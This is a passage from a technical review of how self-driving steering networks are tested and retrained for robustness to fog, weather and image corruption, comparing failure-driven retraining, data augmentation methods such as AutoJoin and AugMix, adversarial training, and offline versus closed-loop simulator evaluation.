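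A network that always steers straight satisfies $N(\tau(x))=N(x)$, whether $\tau$ adds fog, rain or darkness. DeepTest's rule would catch this network on sharp bends because it uses the driver's angle, but a rule that compares only the network's two predictions would not.

Mostafa and colleagues also compared retraining on failed relations with retraining on all of them, and retraining on failures gave higher robustness (85% against 76%). This comparison is hard to trust. They say they used 1% of CIFAR-10 as labelled data, but the figures for retraining on failures are identical to those from an earlier experiment that used only 0.1% of the whole dataset, so the two methods may not have had the same training data.

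To detect overfitting that the loop hides, the developer can retrain on images from one fog program and keep a second program, preferably one that thickens fog with distance, only for testing. Suppose the failure rate falls from 30% to 5% on images from the first program. If it falls from 28% to 8% on images from the second, most of the gain has transferred. If it falls only to 25%, the network has mainly learned the first program's fog. A control arm would show how much of either drop would have happened anyway.

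The second program is useful only as long as its results don't influence training. If the developer uses them to choose the fog strength or to decide when to stop, the network can gradually overfit to that program too. If the developer retrains the network on the second program's failures, that program is no longer an independent test, and the next round needs a third program.

Two fog programs can also share a fault, such as leaving in the shadows from a sunny day, and a network that relied on it would pass both tests. A recording of a person driving in real fog avoids this, and the driver's steering supplies the labels. Even a short recording from a road the network had never seen would be a useful check.

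## Does it work better than ordinary data augmentation?

Adding altered images to the training data makes a steering network better at handling similar alterations, whether the images come from a search for failures or from ordinary data augmentation. In the closest steering experiment, choosing the image changes that hurt the network most gave 1 to 6 percentage points more accuracy on altered images than adding every change, out of total gains of 9 to 21 points. A later method that set the strength of each change at random did better than the search on most tests.

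### A fair test

Suppose a generator adds fog of random thickness to 10,000 road images and the network fails on 1,000 of them. The developer retrains one copy of the network on the 1,000 failures and an identical copy on 1,000 images drawn at random from all 10,000, of which about 100 will be failures. Both copies get the same number of training steps and the same labeling rule, so any difference in their performance on new images comes from the choice of training images.

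A third arm is worth adding because the failures will mostly be images with thick fog, so the first arm could do better simply because it trains on thicker fog. The third arm would use fog as thick as in the failures but ignore the network's predictions. If it did as well as the first, a developer could skip the search for failures and train on thicker fog. A fourth arm would train for longer on the original data alone, a control that the DeepTest experiment lacked.

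No published steering study appears to have compared retraining on failure-causing test inputs with ordinary data augmentation. Researchers more often compare their method with a network trained on unaltered recordings, which is a weak baseline because developers rarely train driving networks that way. DAVE-2 learned from shifted and rotated views. Jaeger and colleagues used the picture from their randomly moved second camera half the time. *DriveSuprim* (2025) trains a path planner on rotated views because ordinary recordings contain too much straight driving. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026), the planner trained on artificial extra viewpoints was more robust than the proposed method, and every other planner, under every camera change tested.

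### Training on the level that hurts most

The steering experiment closest to a fair test is in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, which Shen, Zheng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They measured mean accuracy (MA), the share of predictions within a given distance of the driver's angle, averaged over six distances: 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75. These are almost certainly degrees at the steering wheel, since a car's front wheels cannot turn by 75 degrees. The score is generous, because a network that is 20 degrees off on every image still gets 33%.

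They used nine basic image changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For a colour shift towards the lighter end, each pixel value $v$ becomes

$$v'=255\alpha+(1-\alpha)v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha=1$ every pixel has the maximum amount of green, say, and the green channel carries no information.

The method starts with a network trained on clean images and measures how much accuracy it loses as each change gets stronger. Strengths of blur and strengths of colour are not comparable, so the team put them all on one scale, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network extracts features from the clean and the altered images, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are. The steering network's sensitivity to a change is then

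$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MA}}{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}$$

The team placed strength levels close together where accuracy drops quickly and far apart where it hardly changes. They used five levels each for blur, noise and distortion, and ten for each colour shift (five darker and five lighter). This gives 75 altered copies of the dataset.

Training then proceeds in rounds. For each of the nine changes, the program finds the level on which the current network has the lowest accuracy. It merges those nine altered copies with the clean images, trains the network on all ten for a few epochs, and searches again:

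$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{p}\ \mathrm{MA}(\theta,U_p)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $p$ the chosen levels and $U_p$ the merged training set. A last stage fine-tunes the network on clean images and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall. The team also added a branch to the network that processes fine and coarse detail separately, to help with blur and noise.

This procedure selects strength levels, not individual failures, so each chosen copy includes images that the network already handles. *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images* (2021), by the same team, describes an earlier version and reports the accuracy of a clean-trained network at every level. The strongest level was the most harmful for eight of the nine changes, so choosing the hardest level at the start may mostly mean using the maximum strength.

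### What "up to 87%" and "up to 77%" measure

Shen and colleagues tested DAVE-2's architecture on driving recordings from Audi, Honda, Waymo and the developer Sully Chen. Waymo's recordings lack steering angles, so for those the network probably predicted how fast the car was turning. The tests used clean images, the 75 altered copies, mixtures of all nine changes, and seven effects absent from training: snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

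The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 87% on mixtures and up to 77% on unseen effects. These are the largest gains on single test sets, both from the Audi data, and are measured against a network trained without augmentation. The table gives the accuracy gain for each dataset and, for comparison, the average gain of AugMix, a general augmentation method that layers randomly chosen changes on top of each other.

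| Recordings | Mixtures, largest | Mixtures, average | Unseen, largest | Unseen, average | Unseen, AugMix average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi | 87.6 | 62.4 | 77.2 | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| Sully Chen | 33.2 | 22.1 | 33.9 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Honda (10,000 images) | 28.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Honda (100,000 images) | 65.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Waymo | 21.3 | 18.2 | 57.0 | 31.1 | 29.1 |

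On unseen effects, the method beat AugMix by between 0.7 and 5.3 points on average, which is a much smaller advantage than 77%.

The gains on the Sully Chen recordings are percentage points. The earlier version lists accuracies for these recordings, and their average across the 75 altered copies rises from 65.5% to 86.2%, which matches the reported gain of 20.7. If the Audi gains are also percentage points, the network without augmentation scored at most 12.4% on the mixture with the largest gain. Every prediction within 75 degrees of the correct angle earns at least a sixth of full credit, so at least a quarter of that network's predictions missed by more than 75 degrees. The size of the gain therefore reflects the comparison network's failure more than the retrained network's accuracy.

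The gains on unseen effects also varied widely around the average. On the Sully Chen recordings, the earlier version of the method gained 28 points on frost, 16 on snow and 15 on fog. It gained only 3 on JPEG compression, 2 on zoom blur and 1 on pixelation, and it lost 2 on motion blur despite training on ordinary blur. Simulated frost, snow and fog all whiten the picture, much as the lighter colour shifts in training do, so they may have been less unfamiliar to the network than "unseen" suggests.

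Neighbouring frames are a problem here too. The team sampled the Audi drive at 15 frames a second and the Sully Chen drive at 5, then split the frames at random, with 20 of every 23 going to training. About 98% of test frames would then have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. This inflates the accuracy of every method, so it affects the absolute accuracies more than the differences between methods.

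### Choosing hard images or adding varied ones

In one arm, Shen and colleagues merged all the altered copies into the training data without selecting among them, which comes close to ordinary data augmentation. The table shows the gains of this arm and of two versions of the method over the network trained without augmentation, again in points on the Sully Chen recordings.

| Test images | All altered copies | Hardest levels | Hardest levels, with detail branch and clean fine-tuning |
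|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| One change | 20.0 | 20.7 | 23.9 |
| Mixtures | 12.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Unseen effects | 7.9 | 9.1 | 13.8 |

The middle column is the fairest measure of selection because its figures are identical to those of the earlier version, which had neither the detail branch nor the fine-tuning stage. Adding every altered copy without selection achieved 96% of the gain on single changes, 87% on unseen effects and 67% on mixtures. Choosing the hardest levels supplied the rest, which was a large amount only on mixtures. The detail branch and the fine-tuning stage together added more than selection did on single changes and unseen effects.

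Shen and colleagues report the full method's gain on single changes as 23.9 points in one table and 22.9 in another, apparently for the same network and data. If two runs can differ by a point, the advantage of 0.8 or 1.1 points from selection could be chance.

The two arms also differed in their share of clean images. An epoch on all the altered copies contains up to 76 versions of each image, one of them clean, so clean images make up about 1% of the training. An epoch on the hardest levels contains ten versions, one of them clean, which raises the share to 10%. That could explain the better result on clean images even if choosing hard levels had no benefit. An arm with nine randomly chosen altered copies per round would have had the same share of clean images as the hardest-levels arm.

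### Random strengths in AutoJoin

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, who included two members of Shen's team, came close to running that random arm in *AutoJoin* (2022). They reran the earlier method on the same four sets of recordings. They criticised its fixed strength levels, which limit the conditions the network sees, and reported plain accuracy instead of gains because a gain doesn't show how good the network is.

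AutoJoin uses each image once per epoch and applies one of 15 changes to it, cycling through all 15 in shuffled order. The strength of each change is random, between zero and a ceiling that starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the maximum after each epoch in which training improved. AutoJoin doesn't check which changes currently hurt the network's performance. It also adds a decoder, an extra set of layers trained to restore the clean image from the altered one. This trains the shared layers to keep the information that survives the alteration. The developer removes the decoder after training.

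The table shows mean accuracy for DAVE-2's architecture on the Sully Chen recordings. Villarreal and colleagues also tested AugMax and MaxUp. AugMax supplements AugMix's images with versions that an attack has made harder for the network. MaxUp makes several random versions of each image and trains on the one the network handles worst.

| Training method | Clean | One change | Mixtures | Unseen effects |
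|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 86.2 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| AugMix | 86.2 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 74.7 |
| AugMax | 85.3 | 81.2 | 51.5 | 76.5 |
| MaxUp | 79.2 | 77.4 | 61.7 | 73.5 |
| Hardest levels (Shen) | 87.4 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| AutoJoin without decoder | 88.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoJoin, random choice of Shen's levels | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.7 | 80.9 |
| AutoJoin | 89.5 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 81.9 |

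Without the decoder, AutoJoin is ordinary data augmentation with a gradually rising strength. It beat the search for hard levels in all four columns, by about a point on clean images and single changes, 2.6 points on unseen effects and 9 on mixtures. (By average error in degrees instead of accuracy, the search was very slightly ahead on clean images and single changes.)

The next row uses the same five strengths as Shen's method but picks among them at random. It keeps the decoder, which added one or two points in the other comparison. Allowing for that, random choice would be about level with choosing the hardest on clean images, a point behind on single changes, and ahead on mixtures and unseen effects. This is the closest the steering literature comes to testing the two ways of choosing at the same strengths, and it shows no clear advantage for choosing the hardest. But the two methods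 also differed in their loss functions and in how many images they used, and Villarreal and colleagues do not show how much results varied between runs.

AugMix and AugMax are a closer comparison, because AugMax starts from AugMix's images. Adding the harder versions raised accuracy on altered images by 1.6 to 1.8 points on the Sully Chen recordings and by 1.2 to 2.6 on Audi's. It lowered accuracy on clean images by just under a point in both. AugMax trains on the extra images as well as the originals, so part of the gain may come from having more training images. On the Audi data, its average error was slightly worse than AugMix's on every test, even though more of its predictions fell within the thresholds. Hard examples probably do have some value, despite the small loss in accuracy on clean images.

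The rerun also casts doubt on the headline Audi result. The method gained 62 points on mixtures in the original experiment but 24 in the rerun, from 43.1% to 67.4%. Adding 62 points to 43.1% would exceed 100%, so the original experiment must have used a much worse starting network or much harsher test mixtures.

AutoJoin's advantage over the search varies with the dataset. With a larger network on Honda data, it was 4 points better than the search on unseen effects and 0.6 points worse on clean images. On Waymo data the two performed about the same, except on mixtures, where the search was 3 points better. Aarya later used AutoJoin's design for tilted images but trained it on steering error alone, without the image-restoring part.

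### Guided and uniform sampling on real bad weather

*Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group as the original method, trains networks to label every pixel of a street photograph. Its results therefore apply to steering only by analogy, but the experiment includes an arm that the steering study lacked, in which the program samples augmentation strengths uniformly instead of using the sensitivity measurements.

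They also stopped favouring the hardest levels. Their formula samples each level in proportion to the square of the network's accuracy on it, so levels the network handles well come up more often, although a figure caption in the same paper describes the opposite. They reasoned that in segmentation, unlike classification, robustness rises and falls with accuracy on clean images.

The table shows the average overlap with the human labelling, out of 100, after training on clear-weather street scenes from Cityscapes.

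| Test images | Uniform strengths | Guided strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| One change | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| Unseen simulated effects | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 27.1 | 26.3 |

Guided sampling helped most on the changes used in training and only slightly on unseen simulated effects. On photographs of real bad weather, uniform sampling was marginally better. Any augmentation was far better than none, which scored 14.6. TrivialAugment and RandAugment, two off-the-shelf methods that choose changes at random, scored 26.0 on the same photographs. Two of the tables label the columns for this test differently, but the smaller figure must be the overlap, because a class's overlap cannot exceed its accuracy.

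A developer who cares about real weather would therefore have gained almost nothing from the sensitivity analysis in this experiment. On other measures, such as average accuracy per class, guided sampling was ahead by nearly 3 points, so the two methods are best regarded as close.

### Adversarial training and clean steering error

Adversarial training, or training on images from an adversarial attack, is the most aggressive way of choosing hard images. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, measured how it affects steering on clean images. They trained three networks (Epoch, a version of DAVE-2, and VGG16, a large image-recognition network adapted to steering) on about 33,800 Udacity images. They attacked each network in five ways and retrained it separately with the images from each attack.

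Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful when it moved the prediction by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Retraining clearly helped against only the weakest attack, which changes every pixel slightly in five steps. The ranges in the table cover the five retrained versions of each network.

| Network | Clean RMSE before | Clean RMSE after | Weakest attack's success before | Weakest attack's success after |
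|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.096 | 0.089 to 0.103 | 59% | 39% to 53% |
| DAVE-2 | 0.106 | 0.112 to 0.116 | 32% | 11% to 16% |
| VGG16 | 0.091 | 0.079 to 0.092 | 16% | 3% to 7% |

Clean error rose by 6% to 10% in all five retrainings of DAVE-2. It fell in three of five for Epoch and in four of five for VGG16, by up to 13% for VGG16. DAVE-2, the smaller network, may lack the capacity to fit both kinds of image, but three networks with one training run each are too little evidence to establish that. All the retrained networks had still learned to steer, since their errors were below the RMSE of 0.207 that comes from steering straight ahead on every image.

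Retraining lowered the weakest attack's success rate whichever attack had supplied the training images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from extra or more varied data. Deng and colleagues did not check this by retraining a network on images with random pixel noise. The other four attacks succeeded on at least 89% of images after retraining, even when the network had trained on images from the same attack.

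Stronger adversarial training can do much more damage. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the road's curvature from camera images, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. They measured crashes in a simulator instead of steering error. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 drives in summer and winter scenes without leaving the road, but no network trained with the larger attack strengths could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and night scenes, which were absent from the training data.

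Lechner and colleagues tried larger networks, smoother activation functions and an improved training procedure, and some of these reduced the damage. Standard training still gave the best driving overall. These results, like those from other pixel attacks, are weak evidence about fog, but they show that harder training images can do more harm than good.

### What the search costs

Both arms need the same amount of labeling, so choosing hard images adds only computing time. Shen's method has to generate about 2.1 million images before training starts, measure the network's performance on the altered copies to set the levels, and test the network again before every round.

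Villarreal and colleagues timed the methods on the Honda data with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. An epoch took 131 seconds with AutoJoin, 164 with AugMix and 785 with Shen's method, or about 18, 23 and 109 hours over the 500 epochs they used. Shen's method used about six times the computing time of AutoJoin and ten times as many images per epoch, but did worse on three of the four tests.

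Shen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about speed. On the smaller Sully Chen dataset, their method was more accurate after 2,500 seconds of training than its rivals were after 25,000. Both findings can be right, since a slower epoch may also improve accuracy more. But the 2021 comparison did not include AutoJoin, so a developer would need to compare the methods at equal computing time to know which is more efficient.

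No one has compared a steering network retrained on images that individually failed a metamorphic relation with one retrained on the same number of random images from the same generator. Nor has anyone matched the two sets for the strength of their transformations, or tested a coverage-guided generator such as DeepTest against AugMix or AutoJoin on steering. The steering benchmark uses simulated fog and snow, so the finding about real weather comes only from segmentation.

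A convincing version would need repeated runs, because the difference to detect is small. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference four times out of five takes about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 1^2}{1^2}\approx 16$$

runs per arm. At AutoJoin's speed on the Honda data, 16 runs would occupy one graphics card for about 12 days, and a network as small as DAVE-2 should need much less.

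## Does the retrained network keep the car on the road?

In two experiments, researchers retrained a version of DAVE-2 and then let it drive a simulated car. Both retrained networks left their lane less often than before in the conditions they were retrained for. However, one weaved more within its lane, and one version of the other failed on a few roads it used to complete. Neither experiment had a control arm, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the altered images or chosen failures and how much from extra training.

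Closed-loop results like these matter because a lower error on stored images need not mean better driving.

### Equal errors, different drives

Two networks have the same MSE if each misses the correct front-wheel angle by 0.1 degrees on every image of a straight road, even if one always errs to the right and the other alternates between right and left.

A constant steering error $\delta$ (in radians) bends the car's path. After $t$ seconds at speed $v$, a car with a distance $L$ between its axles is off its line by about

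$$y\approx\frac{\delta\,(vt)^2}{2L}$$

With $L$ = 2.85 m and a speed of 15 m/s, a constant error of 0.1 degrees moves the car a metre sideways in 3.8 seconds. The alternating errors almost cancel, so at 20 images a second they move the car only a few millimetres each second.

The network's response to its own mistakes matters too. In the earlier example of a car half a metre off centre, the single-arc correction was 0.18 degrees, or 0.36 degrees per metre. A network that steers back at that rate and straightens the car as it returns would settle about 28 cm from the centre, where the correction balances its constant error. A network that ignores its lane position would drive off the road. Both networks get the same score on stored images taken near the lane centre.

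### How often offline tests miss a failure

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They ran three Udacity competition networks (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) through 90 scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A network passed the offline test if its average error over a scenario was below 2.5 degrees, and passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

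| Network | Unsafe drives, out of 90 | Unsafe drives that passed offline | Safe drives that failed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

The two tests gave different results in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors building up over time.

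Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 drives with a high offline error (97%) were unsafe, but so were 150 of the 194 drives with an acceptable offline error (77%). Offline testing therefore gave good reason to reject a network but little reason to trust one. The networks had learned from real, sunny recordings and generally drove badly in this simulator, so the proportions might differ for a network better suited to it.

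The team then looked for road or weather conditions in which the less demanding offline test could replace a drive. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule predicted agreement between the two tests only 71% of the time.

### The three seconds before the car leaves the road

Studies differ on how large this disagreement is. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and found that offline errors usually did reveal a coming failure if they were measured in the right place.

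The earlier design drew two main objections. First, the simulator's autopilot supplied the correct angles, and it drove down the middle of the lane while the network drifted towards the edge, so the offline test lacked the images on which the network went wrong. Second, averaging over a whole drive hides a short, serious error. A network that is off by 1 degree for 17 seconds and by 8 degrees for the last three has an average error of 2.05 degrees, and it passes.

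Stocco and colleagues used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, and a simulated copy of it. They printed an 11 m track on a mat and trained Autumn and Chauffeur separately for the real and simulated versions. Then, while the car drove, they altered its camera images in 18 ways, including noise, blur and fog, until it left the track. For each failure, they took the last three seconds of images and labelled each one with the steering angle of the most similar image in the human-driven training data. They did the same for 18 uneventful scenarios from clean laps.

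| Car | Network | Agreement between offline and closed-loop results | Failures missed offline, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Autumn | 94% | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated | Chauffeur | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Physical | Autumn | 83% | 2 | 4 |
| Physical | Chauffeur | 86% | 0 | 5 |

When they averaged over the whole drive again, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. The replication supports the original study on that point.

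The high agreement is less useful to a developer than it looks, because nobody can pick out the last three seconds before a failure until the car has failed. The method therefore explains crashes better than it predicts them. The test cases were also easy to tell apart, because every altered drive ended off the track and every clean one went well. Some false alarms arose because the human and the network drove differently. After one bend, for example, the driver made a quick correction on the straight and the network did not, which counted as a large error although the car was safe.

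*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compares offline testing to unit testing in ordinary software, where a tester checks one component by itself. In their view, offline testing can expose a badly trained network but is a poor guide to performance on the road. Stocco and colleagues also cite Codevilla and colleagues, who found in the CARLA simulator that two networks with similar prediction errors could differ substantially in how well they drove.

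DeepTest's retraining results are averages over a whole test set, a kind of measurement that missed half or more of the failures here. Epoch's lower error on foggy images is encouraging, but it does not show whether Epoch would stay in its lane in fog.

### Fine-tuning DAVE-2 on two altered roads

Lambertenghi and colleagues did run that kind of test, using a version of DAVE-2 that controls the throttle as well as the steering. They first trained it on clear-weather drives by the position-tracking controller described earlier, which also slows the car when it strays from its lane.

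The researchers then generated two new roads in the Udacity simulator and let the trained network drive them while their tool altered each camera image, using the alterations from their earlier tests at five strengths each. They fine-tuned the network on these images for one epoch, with the controller's steering and throttle as labels. They tested it on separate roads, in normal conditions and in seven kinds of weather or lighting built into the simulator.

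The table shows the success rates converted to numbers of completed roads. Jitter measures how quickly the car moves sideways, relative to the width of the lane, and includes only the runs the car completed.

| Condition | Completed before, out of 14 | Completed after, out of 14 | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 11 | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Fog | 2 | 8 | 4.18% | 3.93% |
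| Dawn | 8 | 9 | 2.56% | 4.47% |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 12 | 2.66% | 3.33% |
| Rain | 6 | 11 | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 | 2.68% | 3.98% |
| Snow | 5 | 11 | 3.08% | 4.39% |
| Starry night | 3 | 11 | 2.78% | 3.29% |

The paper describes 15 test roads, but its percentages fit only 14. In normal conditions, for example, it reports five failures and a 64% success rate, which is nine successes out of 14. With 15 roads, the rate would be 67%.

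The paper's starting success rate of 5% for the dark setting must be wrong. The paper also reports seven failures there, and seven failures in 14 runs is a 50% success rate, so the printed figure has probably lost a zero. The paper's largest claimed gain, up to 80 points, is the difference between 5% and 85%, but the correct gain in the dark setting is about 36 points. With that corrected, the largest gain in the table is 57 points, in moonshine and starry night, where completed roads rose from three to eleven.

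The improvement from 64% to 78% in normal conditions comes from two roads. If two results changed by chance, both would improve one time in four. The night-time gains are much more convincing, because eight results would all improve by chance about once in 256 times. However, the 98 weather runs are not 98 independent tests, because one fine-tuned network drove the same 14 roads in each condition.

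Comparing each kind of weather with normal conditions shows more about what the network learned. Before fine-tuning, it failed on five roads in normal conditions and on 64 of the 98 weather runs. Five failures in each of the seven kinds of weather would have made 35, so weather accounted for 29 extra failures. After fine-tuning, it failed on three roads in normal conditions and on 25 weather runs, four more than the 21 expected if weather made no difference. In rain, snow, moonshine and starry night, it failed on three roads in each, the same number as in normal conditions. These may be the same three roads, too difficult for the network in any weather, but the published results don't identify them.

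### More weaving after fine-tuning

Jitter rose in seven of the eight conditions. It rose by only about 9% in rain but more than doubled in normal conditions, though Lambertenghi and colleagues call the rise generally minimal.

Part of the rise in jitter could come from the average now including harder roads that the car didn't complete before retraining. If this explained the whole rise in normal conditions, with no change on the nine roads the car had already completed, the two new roads would need an average jitter of about 18%. That is nearly eight times the old average, so the car probably did weave more on those nine roads.

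Speed may explain some of the rise in jitter at night. Before fine-tuning, the network took an average of 98 seconds on the roads it completed in moonlight, and afterwards it took 25. A faster car moves sideways faster for the same steering error. In normal conditions, the average time rose from 28 to 35 seconds, but jitter still increased.

Whether the weaving is dangerous depends on its width, which the jitter figure does not show. It makes the ride worse for passengers, and an error averaged over stored images could easily fail to reflect it. The researchers conclude that making a network more robust should not make its steering less precise or smooth.

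### What caused the improvement?

Unlike the original data, the fine-tuning data came from new roads, had altered images, and were collected while the network itself was driving.

The last difference could be very important. The controller drove the car when the original training data was collected and presumably kept it close to the lane centre, so the data contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. On the two new roads, the network made mistakes, and the controller recorded how to steer back and when to slow down. Roboticists call this technique dataset aggregation, and it can improve driving without any altered images. Gao and colleagues' recovery data worked in a similar way, though extra training alone also helped their control model.

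Two control experiments would have separated these explanations. In one, the network would drive the two new roads with clear images while the controller recorded its corrections. In the other, the team would alter the original training images, keep their labels, and fine-tune for one epoch. The extra failures in bad weather nearly disappeared, which suggests that the altered images did help, since clear images give no practice at reading a dark road. But a network that has learned to recover also survives more of the mistakes that darkness causes, so the figures don't establish that the altered images helped.

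The controller recorded continuously, so the fine-tuning data included stretches where the network drove well on an altered image. The experiment was therefore not strictly retraining on failures, and can be seen as data augmentation with better labels.

Another concern is that the test weather resembles the alterations. The library includes filters for fog, snow, brightness and contrast, and the test conditions included fog, snow and several dark skies. The simulator draws its weather differently from the filters, so this is still a harder test than most in the steering literature. Rain is the most independent case because the library had no rain filter. The number of completed roads rose by five in rain and by six each in fog and snow, so the gain does not seem to depend on having a matching filter.

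Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a parallel offline experiment with SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street image. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on altered images of a new street route. The average overlap between its labels and the correct ones rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather. The improvement in clear weather again suggests that the new scenes contributed to the gains, along with the alterations.

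### Searching for roads that make the network fail

A generator can also change the road instead of the picture. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) presents DeepAtash-LR, which searches for simulated roads that have features the tester chooses and that a steering network cannot drive. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes an earlier version, DeepAtash, which the team tried on classifiers of handwritten digits and film reviews.

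This approach avoids the problem of copied labels because the simulator can compute a correct steering angle for every point on the new road.

The tester picks a pair of features, such as how sharp the sharpest bend is and how many turns the road has, and a range for each. The program starts with random roads and moves their control points, keeping the changes that bring a road closer to the chosen ranges. It also favours roads that differ from those it has already found and roads that bring the car closer to leaving its lane. It measures this last quality as

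$$f=\min\left(\frac{w}{2}-d\right)$$

where $w$ is the lane width, $d$ is the car's distance from the lane centre, and the minimum is over the whole drive. In a lane 4 m wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 m scores 0.5. A negative score means that the car crossed the edge of the lane, which counts as a failure.

Each drive in the simulator takes time, so DeepAtash-LR trains simple linear models to predict how a drive would go and simulates a road only when the prediction looks promising. In three comparisons, the earlier version, which lacks these models, found no failing roads in or near the chosen ranges in 60 ten-hour runs. DeepAtash-LR found an average of two to seven per run.

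Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a version of DAVE-2 in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They had trained it for 200 epochs on images from 40 random roads, with steering angles from the simulator's autopilot, and the network completed all ten ordinary test roads. They then added 80% of the failing roads to the original training data, trained for 20 more epochs, and tested the network on the remaining 20%. The table gives results for three pairs of features, with errors on the team's steering scale.

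| Chosen features | Success on held-out failing roads, before | After | MSE on those roads, before | After | Success on ordinary roads, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend and average lane position | 0% | 75% | 0.0150 | 0.0095 | 100% | 99% |
| Sharpest bend and number of turns | 0% | 57% | 0.0301 | 0.0139 | 100% | 93% |
| Number of turns and variation in steering | 0% | 58% | 0.0222 | 0.0159 | 100% | 100% |

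On average, the fine-tuned networks completed 63% of the roads on which the original network had failed. Among the closed-loop steering experiments, this one comes closest to retraining on failures, because the program discarded every road that the network could already drive.

### Did ordinary driving get worse?

On ordinary roads, retraining halved the offline MSE for all three pairs of features, from 0.0006 to 0.0003. The closed-loop success rate in the simulator did not improve; it stayed at 100% for one pair and fell to 99% and 93% for the others. Zohdinasab and colleagues found that the falls were not statistically significant and describe the regression as minimal.

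That may well be right, but the test could not have shown an improvement, because the original network had already completed all ten ordinary roads. The retrained network's 93% success rate means it failed about one drive in fourteen on those roads, even though retraining had halved its offline error. A developer would want tests on many more ordinary roads before accepting that trade-off.

The halved error also suggests that part of the improvement came from extra training. The network made another 20 passes through a fine-tuning set that still contained all the original data. It may have learned ordinary roads better, and some of that skill would carry over to difficult ones. Keeping the original data also protects against forgetting, a precaution Lambertenghi and colleagues skipped by fine-tuning on the new recordings alone.

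The starting rate of 0% also needs careful interpretation, because the test used only roads on which the original network had failed. Some of those failures were probably narrow, so a network with slightly different weights could pass some of these roads without being better overall.

The held-out roads may also resemble the training roads. Both came from the same search, which makes new roads by adjusting old ones, although the program rewards variety. Each run keeps at most ten roads, so a test set probably contained only one or two, and the averages were taken over many repetitions.

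Zohdinasab and colleagues did not fine-tune a network on randomly generated roads. A fair control would use the same number of random roads with the same features, such as sharp bends, whether or not the network failed on them. If a network fine-tuned on those roads did equally well, a developer could add sharper bends without searching for failures.

### From one simulator to another

An improvement in one simulator may not carry over to another. Before the fine-tuning experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested DAVE-2 in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, with a separately trained network for each. Both networks completed all ten test roads on clear images. The table shows how often they completed the roads on altered images, averaged over five strengths of alteration.

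| Alteration | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow filter | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 24% | 82% |
| Fog filter | 54% | 90% |
| Sideways shift | 20% | 64% |
| Contrast change | 90% | 52% |

The snow filter was among the most harmful alterations in the Udacity simulator and almost harmless in the Donkey Car simulator. The researchers attribute this to how the simulators move the car, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car calculates the car's position directly from its commands. Differences between the two trained networks could also matter. Retraining on snow would have had a lot to fix in Udacity and almost nothing in Donkey Car.

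A simulator's built-in weather may also be too easy a test. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used image-generating networks to redraw the road's surroundings while the Udacity simulator handled the physics. A separate check rejected images in which the road had changed shape. In 108 simulated drives, the redrawn scenes exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's built-in conditions did. A network that has become reliable in the built-in fog and snow could still fail often in scenes like these, so they would make a good held-out test after retraining.

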